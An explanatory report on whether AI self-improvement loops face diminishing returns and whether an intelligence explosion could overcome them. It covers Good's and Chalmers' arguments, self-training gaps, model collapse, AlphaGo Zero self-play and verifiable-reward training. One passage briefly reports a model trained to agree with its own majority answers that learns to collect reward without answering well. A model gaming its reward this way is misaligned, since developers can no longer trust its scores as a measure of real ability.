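# Diminishing Returns in AI Self-Improvement, and Whether an Intelligence Explosion Would Overcome Them

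## What is a self-improvement loop, and what does it mean for its returns to diminish?

A self-improvement loop in artificial intelligence is a process in which an AI system's output helps to produce a better AI system, whose output then helps to produce the next. Researchers have discussed such loops since the 1960s, and AI companies now run several kinds. A loop's returns diminish when each round adds less ability than the one before. If the gains shrink fast enough, the loop stalls at some level of ability. If they don't shrink, or if the rounds get shorter faster than the gains shrink, progress could speed up a great deal.

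This report uses several terms from machine learning. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, begins with pretraining, in which a neural network processes a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict what comes next. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Synthetic data is training material that a model produced. Compute is the calculation needed to train or run a model and, loosely, the chips that do it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that developers call a benchmark saturated when models score close to 100 percent. A saturated benchmark has little room to measure further progress.

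### The training loop and the research loop

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that authors use "self-improvement" for models that revise their own answers, models that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. Most of the argument about diminishing returns concerns two of these, automated research and training on self-generated data, which work quite differently.

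In a training loop, a model produces data, a judge or filter throws some of it out, and the model trains on what remains. The recipe (the network design, training method and filtering method) stays the same from round to round. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes a model trained this way to judge answers to questions about images. In each round, the model generates pairs of answers to practise on, then trains on the pairs that remain after a filter removes the unreliable ones. The first round raised its scores on two benchmarks by 10 percent on average, and later rounds added about 3 percent each. Over the same period, the share of data that survived the filter rose from 19 percent to 43 percent, since a better judge produces more usable data.

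The gains from a self-improvement loop depend heavily on where its feedback comes from. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a slowly updated copy of the model writes the problems and checks the data. This is a closed loop, meaning that its only feedback is the model's own judgement. Such a loop can improve the model only to the extent that the model is better at picking good answers than at writing them, a difference called the generation–verification gap. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a model writes programs, and an interpreter (the software that executes code) runs them to produce the correct outputs. The interpreter is an outside check because its outputs don't depend on what the model judges to be correct.

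In a research loop, AI systems do some or all of the research that leads to better AI systems, so the recipe itself changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini models, completed a small loop of this kind by speeding up the training of those models. The models propose programs, automatic evaluators run and score them, and an evolutionary procedure picks which programs go into the next prompt. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made one heavily used piece of Gemini's code 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

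One percent is small, and most of the loop still depended on people. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), before an idea improves a major model, someone has to design the improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch the bugs and fit the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole loop. OpenAI reports that agents now help with much of this work, while people set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

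Gains in the research loop often reduce the compute needed to train a model. In a talk to investors transcribed by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, an Anthropic co-founder explained these gains as "compute multipliers". With a fourfold multiplier, a model that would have taken 100 units of compute to train takes 25. The general measure is algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. One simple version uses the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, at predicting text. By that measure, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

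### Good's argument and the step it leaves open

The statistician I. J. Good described the most ambitious form of the research loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

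Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. He assumes that the machine is a better designer than its makers, but not that its task is as easy as theirs was. The easy improvements may be gone by the time it starts work. A designer twice as good as its predecessor would still make slower progress if its problem were four times as hard.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rebuilt Good's argument step by step and identified the missing premise as its most crucial assumption. He called it a "proportionality thesis", according to which increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He described how it might fail, with a 10 percent increase in intelligence yielding only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if these gains compounded forever, the system would end up only about 21 percent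 above where it began. Chalmers did not think this defeated the argument, because the thesis need not hold all the way to infinity. It has to hold for some class of systems, over enough steps (he suggests a hundred) to get from slightly above human level to far above it.

Good's argument then depends on an unknown quantity that Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking ability an AI gains by using its thinking ability to improve itself. In his pessimistic scenario, results grow only with the logarithm of the work put in, and the gains from reinvestment dwindle almost at once. In his optimistic one, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Economists have since expressed the question using a single number, r, the returns to research effort. In the simplest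 model of fully automated research, progress accelerates if r is above 1.

### Gain per round, per unit of effort and per month

People who say that returns are diminishing may mean that each cycle of the loop adds less than the last, that each unit of effort produces less, or that progress per month is falling. One of these can be true when another is false, which causes a good deal of confusion.

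Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, left a coding agent running for two days to improve the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. The same changes made training a somewhat larger model 11 percent faster. That comes to 20 improvements per round, one per 35 experiments, or 10 per day.

Suppose a second round of 700 experiments finds only 10 improvements, but faster chips finish it in a day. The gains per round and per experiment have both halved, but progress per day is unchanged. Or suppose the second round takes two days again and finds 20 improvements, but needs 1,400 experiments. The gains per round and per day are then unchanged, and only the gain per experiment has fallen.

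This last pattern is common in the history of technology. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed substantially more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress. The yearly results showed no slowdown because a growing number of researchers made up for each one achieving less. The image-judging model shows a related effect. Its later rounds kept a larger share of the generated data but still gained less. If each round generated about the same amount of data, the gain per training example fell even faster than the gain per round.

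How long a round of self-improvement takes can matter more than how much it adds. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times the size of the last. The reaction took two minutes to double because some neutrons emerged after a delay. Without delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same growth factor per generation. In AI, the generation time is how long one trip round the research loop takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that it has had too little attention. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, designing a better pretraining run takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades.

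### Shrinking gains with and without a ceiling

A self-improvement loop can keep improving a system without limit even when each round gains less than the last, as long as the gains fall slowly enough.

If the first round of a self-improvement loop adds 10 points to some score and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, and so on. The total approaches 20 but never passes it, because each round covers half the remaining distance. If round n instead adds 10 divided by n points, the gains are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5, and so on. These gains also shrink toward zero, but their total eventually passes any limit.

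| Rounds completed | Total if each gain is half the last | Total if round n adds 10/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 20.8 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 29.3 |
| 100 | just under 20 | 51.9 |
| 12,367 | just under 20 | just over 100 |

The total in the right-hand column has no ceiling because each doubling of the number of rounds adds at least 5 points, and the number of rounds can keep doubling indefinitely. Rounds 3 and 4 together add 5.8 points, rounds 5 to 8 add 6.3, and rounds 9 to 16 add 6.6.

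Progress can be very slow even without a ceiling. At one round a month, that loop needs about a thousand years to gain 100 points. But if the first round took a month and each later round took half as long as the one before, any number of rounds would fit inside two months. Ord proves more generally that gains of 1/n in round n are enough to pass every limit by a fixed date, provided that the time per round falls towards zero fast enough. He thinks it highly unlikely that real round times could fall that fast.

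The two columns also agree exactly for the first two rounds, so a short record may not be enough to tell the patterns apart. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) trained a model on its own attempts at turning plain requests into spreadsheet formulas. Its accuracy started at 70.1 percent and rose by 2.4 points in the first round and 1.6 in the second. Those gains fit a pattern in which each gain is two-thirds of the one before, which would level off near 77 percent. They also fit gains of 4.8/2, 4.8/3, 4.8/4 and so on, which would continue until accuracy reached 100 percent. The third round added only 0.8 points, less than either pattern predicts, and the model then stopped improving at 74.9 percent.

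### Shapes of growth

These gains form curves when plotted over time. Here, A is a system's ability, k is a constant, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises.

- Linear growth adds the same amount every month (dA/dt = k).
- Exponential growth adds the same percentage every month (dA/dt = kA).
- Growth is faster than exponential when the percentage itself keeps rising, say from 10 percent one month to 20 the next and 30 the month after.
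- S-shaped growth starts out almost exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling K (dA/dt = kA − kA²/K).

In singular growth, the extreme kind of faster-than-exponential growth, the mathematical curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. People in the field expect the model to stop fitting before that date.

Diminishing returns are compatible with several of these shapes. A blog post from Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, describes a case in which the speed of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence then rises roughly as T log T, where T is time. This is only slightly faster than linear growth, far from an explosion, but it never stops. An early exponential is weak evidence against a ceiling, since the first part of an S-curve looks much the same. Anthropic acknowledges that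 its own exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, though it thinks this is unlikely.

Whether returns appear to diminish also depends on the scale used to measure them. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a sceptical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad cites a finding that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other problems. At least for chess, this is weaker evidence of diminishing returns than it seems, because researchers usually measure chess strength in Elo points, and Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. A program that gains Elo at a steady rate is exponentially improving its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is the true one, so a claim that AI's gains are shrinking means little unless the measure is stated.

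### What authors mean by "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion"

The term "recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky's early writings defined it as self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. Anthropic uses the term only for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Ord applies it even where humans still do almost all of the work, and Willison defines it as AI systems helping to train their successors. So one writer can say that recursive self-improvement is already here and another that it may never come, even if they agree on the facts. The terms "training loop" and "research loop" avoid this problem, as long as writers specify how much of the research is automated where that matters.

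The meaning of "intelligence explosion" varies just as much. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which is the same as singular growth. Chalmers uses it for Good's mechanism of machines designing better machines, whether or not anything goes to infinity. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, which is how this report uses the term from here on. An explosion in this sense doesn't require infinite capabilities and can happen even if there is a ceiling, as long as years' worth of progress remains below it.

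Self-sustaining acceleration, a term from Cunningham and colleagues, is a separate condition in which AI progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as chips or human researchers. The acceleration could be quite mild. An intelligence explosion could also depend on a growing supply of chips, in which case it would not be self-sustaining.

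## Why does a model that trains on its own judged output stop improving?

In each round of a closed loop, the model writes several answers to each question, judges them, drops or gives less weight to those it rated poorly, and trains on the rest. Because the model can pick out its better answers, this training improves its first attempts. In most of the closed loops researchers have measured, the first few rounds produce most of the improvement this ability can provide.

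### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this ability a formal definition. Let f be the model that writes the answers and J(f) the average true score of those answers on some task. A judge g gives each answer a score û of its own, and a rule w turns that score into a weight. The simplest rule gives an answer weight 1 if its score passes a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Writing f[w(û)] for the answers after weighting, the generation–verification gap is

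gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f).

In a closed loop, f and g are the same model.

In their illustration, a model has to work out how much a babysitter earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. It gives five answers, three of them right, for a score of 60 percent. Acting as judge, it accepts two of the three right answers and one of the two wrong ones. The accepted answers are therefore 66.7 percent correct, a gap of 6.7 percentage points over the original score. The next round of training would teach the model one wrong calculation along with two right ones.

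A positive gap is not quite enough for improvement. The model's answers must vary, or the judge has nothing to choose between. The retrained model must also match the quality of the selected answers. Song and colleagues show that a round improves the model by at least the gap minus whatever the training step loses.

The gap has to be small when a model is already close to a perfect score. A model that is right 99 percent of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining errors are probably hard to spot. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance to a perfect score and then averages the results.

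They measured both quantities on Qwen, Llama and Yi base models (models with pretraining but no later training) with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in two sets of math problems, the grade-school set GSM8K and the harder MATH, and judged each answer once. The judging methods included a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", a score out of ten after written reasoning, and a knockout tournament between answers.

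When models marked their own answers out of ten, the relative gap grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. Among the Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, it rose from 3 percent at 1.8 billion parameters to 15 percent at 72 billion, with one dip on the way. The absolute gap showed no such trend, staying between 1.7 and 2.5 points for every model from 4 billion parameters up. A stronger model covers a larger share of its remaining distance to a perfect score, but it has less distance left, so it doesn't gain more points. The smallest models mostly gained nothing, because their judgements were too poor to help.

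The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, every model's gap was below one point. On small sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved only 9 percent, but selecting among its own attempts would have added 17 points. Most of the other models gained little or nothing on sudoku. Checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in, but the model still has to be able to do the check.

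The trivia result needs some qualification. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them during training. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it, and the gap usually closed once they had seen the fact often enough to do both. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same pattern with old share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The gap therefore exists mainly for facts that a model has seen only a few times. It may be of little use in a closed loop, because the judge can't select the right answer if the model never writes it.

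### How the gap closes

Song and colleagues then ran the whole loop for several rounds on Qwen-1.5 models. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. On MATH, it took about four rounds. With bare verdicts, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap was gone after one round. The first round raised the accuracy of the two smaller models by more than the gap because training also taught them to put their answers in the format the benchmark requires, so some of the measured improvement was not better reasoning.

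The gap between the model's ordinary answers and its selected ones closes because training moves the first towards the second, while the judge improves more slowly or not at all. Suppose a model scores 50 when it answers once and 70 when it selects among its own answers, and each round of training closes half the gap. If the judge doesn't improve, the ordinary score rises to 60, 65 and 67.5 and levels off at 70. If the selected score rises by a quarter of what the ordinary score gains, both level off near 76.7. If it rises by just as much, the gap stays at 20 points and the model keeps improving.

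| Round | Judge does not improve: ordinary / selected | Judge gains a quarter as much | Judge gains as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 70 | 50 / 70 | 50 / 70 |
| 1 | 60 / 70 | 60 / 72.5 | 60 / 80 |
| 2 | 65 / 70 | 66.3 / 74.1 | 70 / 90 |
| 3 | 67.5 / 70 | 70.2 / 75.0 | 80 / 100 |
| Limit | 70 | 76.7 | none |

The right-hand column reaches the top of the scale after three rounds, so it can't describe a real test for long. But it does show that for a closed loop to keep improving, the model would have to become a better judge as fast as it became a better writer.

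The judge may fall behind as the writer improves. Song and colleagues also had models judge one another's answers on GSM8K, and a fixed judge helped better writers less. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model as judge, selection added 24.9 points to the score of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, 11.5 points to that of a 7-billion-parameter model, and 2.4 points to the judge's own. The gains shrank partly because better models start closer to a perfect score. The rest of the decline is consistent with their explanation that a better writer's errors are harder to detect.

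### The solver–verifier equations

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, wrote this process as a pair of differential equations. They measure ability by uncertainty, meaning how improbable the model finds an answer, so lower values are better. Uₛ is the uncertainty of a single answer (the solver), and Uᵥ is that of the answer the model selects from 16 attempts (the verifier). With G = Uₛ − Uᵥ for the gap between them, the equations are

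dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b) and dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b).

Here α and β set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, and k and b describe how strongly the gap drives both. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β. The gap then shrinks exponentially at the rate k(α − β), and the solver ends at

Uₛ(final) = (αUᵥ(0) − βUₛ(0) + αb/k) / (α − β).

When b is zero, the same formula works with scores instead of uncertainties. Setting α = 1 and β = 0.25, with starting scores of 50 and 70, gives (70 − 12.5)/0.75, or 76.7, as in the table. The closer β is to α, the further away the limit is. If b is above zero, progress stops when the gap shrinks to b/k, because a gap that small no longer produces learning.

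The early part of an exponential curve determines the rest. In the middle column of the table, the gap goes from 20 to 12.5 to 7.8, shrinking by three-eighths each round, so it will fall below one point in the seventh round. Sun and colleagues propose using early measurements this way to estimate where a model will level off and when further training will stop being worthwhile.

Sun and colleagues' evidence supports the shape of the curve better than it supports the forecast. They trained three small Phi models and one small Llama model for ten epochs (passes through the training questions), and exponential curves fitted the uncertainties of Phi-4-mini closely, with R² above 0.9. But those fits use all ten epochs, so they don't show that a curve fitted to the first few epochs would have predicted the last. They also borrowed the equations from physics rather than deriving them from how neural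 networks learn.

The gains before the plateau were considerable. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the MATH training questions rose from 30 to 45 percent. In a separate comparison of one small model at different stages of its training, the fitted α was 146 for the least-trained version and 16 for the version that had already been through reinforcement learning. A finished commercial model has been through a lot of such training, so it may have less to gain from a closed loop than these experiments suggest.

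A model can also become more certain while becoming less accurate. This happened to two of the Phi models after several epochs on MATH, perhaps because they had selected wrong answers that they found highly probable. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a model earns reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Training helps at first, but if it goes on long enough, the model learns to get the reward without answering well, and its performance suddenly collapses.

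### How far the plateau lies below training with true answers

A model may plateau because it has learned all it can from a set of questions, or only because it can learn nothing more from its own judgement. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, used Knights and Knaves puzzles to distinguish these explanations. Each puzzle describes people who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the task is to work out which is which from their statements. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

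Their main model was Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. In the basic version, it wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. A solution counted as good if at least 60 percent of the verdicts were favourable and as bad if at least 60 percent were unfavourable, and the researchers discarded the rest. Training then made the good solutions more probable relative to the bad ones. Three extensions had the model revise a solution after reading its own criticism, go through the whole procedure three times, or train on puzzles with two or three people before moving to puzzles with four or five. The test puzzles had two to eight people.

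| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Accuracy on test puzzles (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0 |
| One round, own judgement | 40.7 |
| One round with revision, own judgement | 42.2 |
| Three rounds, own judgement | 44.1 |
| Easier puzzles, then harder ones, own judgement | 44.8 |
| One round, true answers | 46.6 |
| Easier puzzles, then harder ones, true answers | 53.3 |

The three successive rounds added 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points. Qi and colleagues report a remaining gap of roughly 8 to 13 points from training with true answers, but they measure every strategy against the best true-answer result, 53.3. Comparing each strategy with the same strategy trained on true answers gives smaller gaps of 5.9 points for a single round and 8.5 for easier puzzles followed by harder ones.

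After two rounds of training, the model scored 43.3 percent. A third round on its own judgements raised the score to 44.1 percent, while a third round on the same puzzles with true answers raised it to 52.6 percent. The model could still learn a good deal from those puzzles, but training on its own judgements no longer helped much. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports a larger difference, in which accuracy stayed at about 54 percent under closed self-training but reached 99 percent in a loop with independent checks.

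Qi and colleagues also tested the judge directly, on 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 of the correct solutions and 21 of the incorrect ones, little better than guessing. After one round, it accepted 31 correct and 9 incorrect. The judge improved along with the solver, as in the middle column of the earlier table, but it still rejected 19 of the 50 correct solutions. The loop loses a good training example each time the judge rejects a correct solution. A 1-billion-parameter model recognised only 16 of the 50 correct solutions before training, and its accuracy on the puzzles rose only from 7.8 to 8.4 percent.

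The general shortfall nearly disappeared for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which reached 52.8 percent with revision and 53.6 percent with true answers. This suggests that the shortfall shrinks as models get better at criticising and correcting their own work. But this comparison used only one round of true answers, and the smaller model's shortfall was largest when it had two. None of these closed-loop experiments used a model with more than 72 billion parameters, so they don't show how far the largest current models could get.

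Gains were smaller on questions whose answers are harder to judge. When Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on a broad set of reasoning problems, including proofs, its score on a mathematics benchmark rose by only 1.6 points. Doubling the self-made training data from 20,000 examples to 40,000 brought little further gain and lowered the scores on two of the benchmarks.

### What happens to the variety of answers

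Researchers often measure variety with pass@k, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k shows how many questions the model can solve given enough tries.

In the experiments of Song and colleagues, the loop raised pass@k for small k and lowered it for large k. The model more often got a question right on its first attempt, but there were more questions it got wrong on all 128 attempts. They think this happens because the judge fails to recognise some rare right answers, so training concentrates the model on a common wrong one. Two further tests support this explanation. The variety of answers did not fall when they filtered with the true answers, but it still fell when they used a model ten times larger as the judge, since a better judge also accepts some wrong answers.

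Qi and colleagues found no such loss. Over three rounds, pass@1 on the puzzles rose from 31 to 44 percent, while pass@32 stayed between 77 and 79 percent. The loop made the model more likely to solve on the first try puzzles that it could already solve within 32 tries, but hardly extended the range of puzzles it could solve. After the third round, the model produced at least one correct solution in 32 attempts for 79 percent of the puzzles, but its own judgement could not reliably pick out the correct ones.

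### Model collapse

Without a judge, a model that trains on its own output can get worse instead of levelling off. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained each model on the unfiltered output of the one before and called the result model collapse. In the early stage, the models lose the rare cases in the original data. In the late stage, their output bears little resemblance to that data and often has very little variety.

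Rare cases disappear because every data set is finite. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If that happens, the successor has no examples of the disease to learn from, and neither does any later model. Common cases are very unlikely to disappear in any one round, but given enough rounds, random losses leave only a single case, even if every model learns the frequencies in its training data perfectly. Real models also add errors of their own, because a network can't represent every pattern and training doesn't find the best possible fit.

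Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters, each time on text that the previous version had written. The models got worse at predicting real text, and later ones produced some sentences that the first model would never have written. The damage was minor when each round kept a random 10 percent of the original data.

The main reply was that most studies of collapse throw away the old data in every round, whereas AI developers generally add new data to what they have. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) made this point in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and trained series of small language models on children's stories. When they replaced the previous data with each model's output, errors on real stories rose round after round. When they instead added the output to all the earlier data, including the original stories, errors stayed level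 or fell. The larger amount of data did not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved this for linear regression, which is simple enough to solve mathematically. If synthetic data replace the old data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, round i adds only 1/i² as much error as the first round, so the total never exceeds about 1.65 times the first round's error. In an intermediate case, each model trains only on the latest model's output, but on more of it each time. Round i then adds 1/i as much as the first, so the total is the series from the previous section, which grows slowly but without limit. After 100 rounds, the total error is 100 times the first round's if data are replaced, 1.6 times if they accumulate, and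 5.2 times in the intermediate case. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the result for linear regression by showing that collapse happens with probability one when data are replaced and that accumulation almost surely prevents it.

Accumulation did not prevent all damage. In a model that generates pictures of faces, errors still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that, in a regression model where synthetic data differ from real data by some fixed amount, the harm vanishes only if the share of synthetic data shrinks towards zero. This is consistent with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof that the damage has an upper limit, because that limit can be above zero.

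Much of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows for ever. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it reported collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

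There is less agreement on how much real data a loop needs. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, when data accumulate, a series of models can stay accurate even as the real share of the data approaches zero, provided that the training sets are large enough and some standard statistical assumptions hold. It also constructs cases where those assumptions fail and the models collapse arbitrarily fast. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues instead that small fixed shares of human data are not enough and that the amount needed is greater than earlier work implied. According to the summary in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome of recursive training depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains, and how the training set grows.

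Collapse is therefore a weaker objection to self-improvement than it first appeared, because developers can keep their original data and filter what they add. Keeping old data limits how much a model can lose, but it doesn't supply the better judgement that further gains require. Schaeffer and colleagues, who think predictions of catastrophe rest on unrealistic experiments, still regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat. That loss may not show up in average error, because rare cases contribute so little to it.

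## Does the loop keep going when the feedback comes from outside the model?

Closed loops stall because a model can't correct mistakes it doesn't recognise. An outside check removes that limit by supplying information the model lacks. For example, a unit test can show that a program fails even when the model was confident it would work. The check also stays equally accurate as the model improves, whereas the model's own judgement tends to fall behind. That is why a third round of training on the Knights and Knaves puzzles helped much more with true answers than with the model's own verdicts.

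But a check can only grade the answers a model produces. If the model gets every problem wrong, or already gets every problem right, it can't learn from even a perfect check.

### Self-play in Go and chess

The best-known loop with an outside check is self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing against itself. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues (2017) used self-play to train AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules alone.

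AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations of the game. Given a position, the network suggests moves and estimates who will win. The search uses those suggestions to explore further ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. The network then trains to predict the moves the search chose and the player who won. A better network makes the search stronger, so the next games give the network better moves to imitate.

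Self-play also keeps the opponent at the right difficulty. An improving program would soon win every game against a fixed opponent, and the results would no longer help separate its good moves from its bad ones. A copy of itself is always about as strong as it is, so either side can win. When one side finds a new strategy that works, the other has to learn to counter it.

According to DeepMind (2017), the company that built it, AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and went on to beat an earlier, champion-defeating version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues report that the method can reach a superhuman level in a couple of days and five million games. Progress then slowed. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* lists Elo ratings of 3,739 for the earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero after 40 days. So AlphaGo Zero went from random play to roughly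 AlphaGo Lee's level in the first few days, then gained about 1,450 points over the remaining five weeks.

Those later gains were still large on Elo's logarithmic scale, where a player with a 200-point advantage wins about 75 percent of games. AlphaGo Zero gained an average of roughly 40 points a day over those five weeks, enough to improve its odds against a fixed opponent by about a quarter each day. Skill at Go must have a ceiling, since there is a perfect way to play, but we can't tell from a flattening curve whether a program is near that ceiling or only near the limit of its own network and search.

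DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used a single design for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), it was slightly stronger than AlphaGo Zero at Go and also stronger than the leading chess and shogi programs. Self-play had taught it which positions were worth examining. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that in chess it examined about 80,000 positions per second, while its opponent Stockfish examined 70 million.

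Board games suit this kind of loop unusually well because the rules make every result very easy to determine and an opponent of the right strength is always available. Language models have neither advantage on most tasks.

### Verifiable rewards for language models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model using an outside check on its answers. A program grades each answer, giving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a math problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for a coding problem it runs unit tests.

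In a widely used version called GRPO, the model answers each problem several times, and training compares the answers with one another. Each answer gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

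If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems just beyond a model's ability, where it most needs to learn, are the most likely to produce no signal.

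The cost of a useful group of answers follows from the model's chance of success on each attempt:

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of eight with both right and wrong answers | Attempts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 99 percent | 8 |
| 10 or 90 percent | 57 percent | 14 |
| 1 or 99 percent | 7.7 percent | 104 |
| 0.1 or 99.9 percent | 0.8 percent | about 1,000 |

Learning from a problem therefore takes little compute only while the model solves it some of the time. As the model improves, more of a fixed problem set becomes too easy to be useful. The model rarely solves the remaining problems, and each success takes a lot of compute.

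### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. If it only improves reliability, pretraining limits how far the loop can go.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing base models with reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, coding and questions about images. They gave the models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, a measure called pass@k. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and overtook them. On a set of 30 competition problems, one base model solved 23 given enough attempts, while its trained version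 solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

A model can guess the right answer to a math problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 grade-school problems that the base model rarely solved, at least one of its solutions used sound reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the coding results, since a program can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by accident.

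They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on 2,000 competition problems:

| Training steps | Accuracy on training problems (percent) | Accuracy on new problems (percent) | New problems solved within 256 attempts (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Successive blocks of 150 training steps raised accuracy on new problems by 14.9 points, then 2.0, then 1.2, while the range of problems the model could solve at all shrank. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning did better than its base model no matter how many attempts each was allowed per problem.

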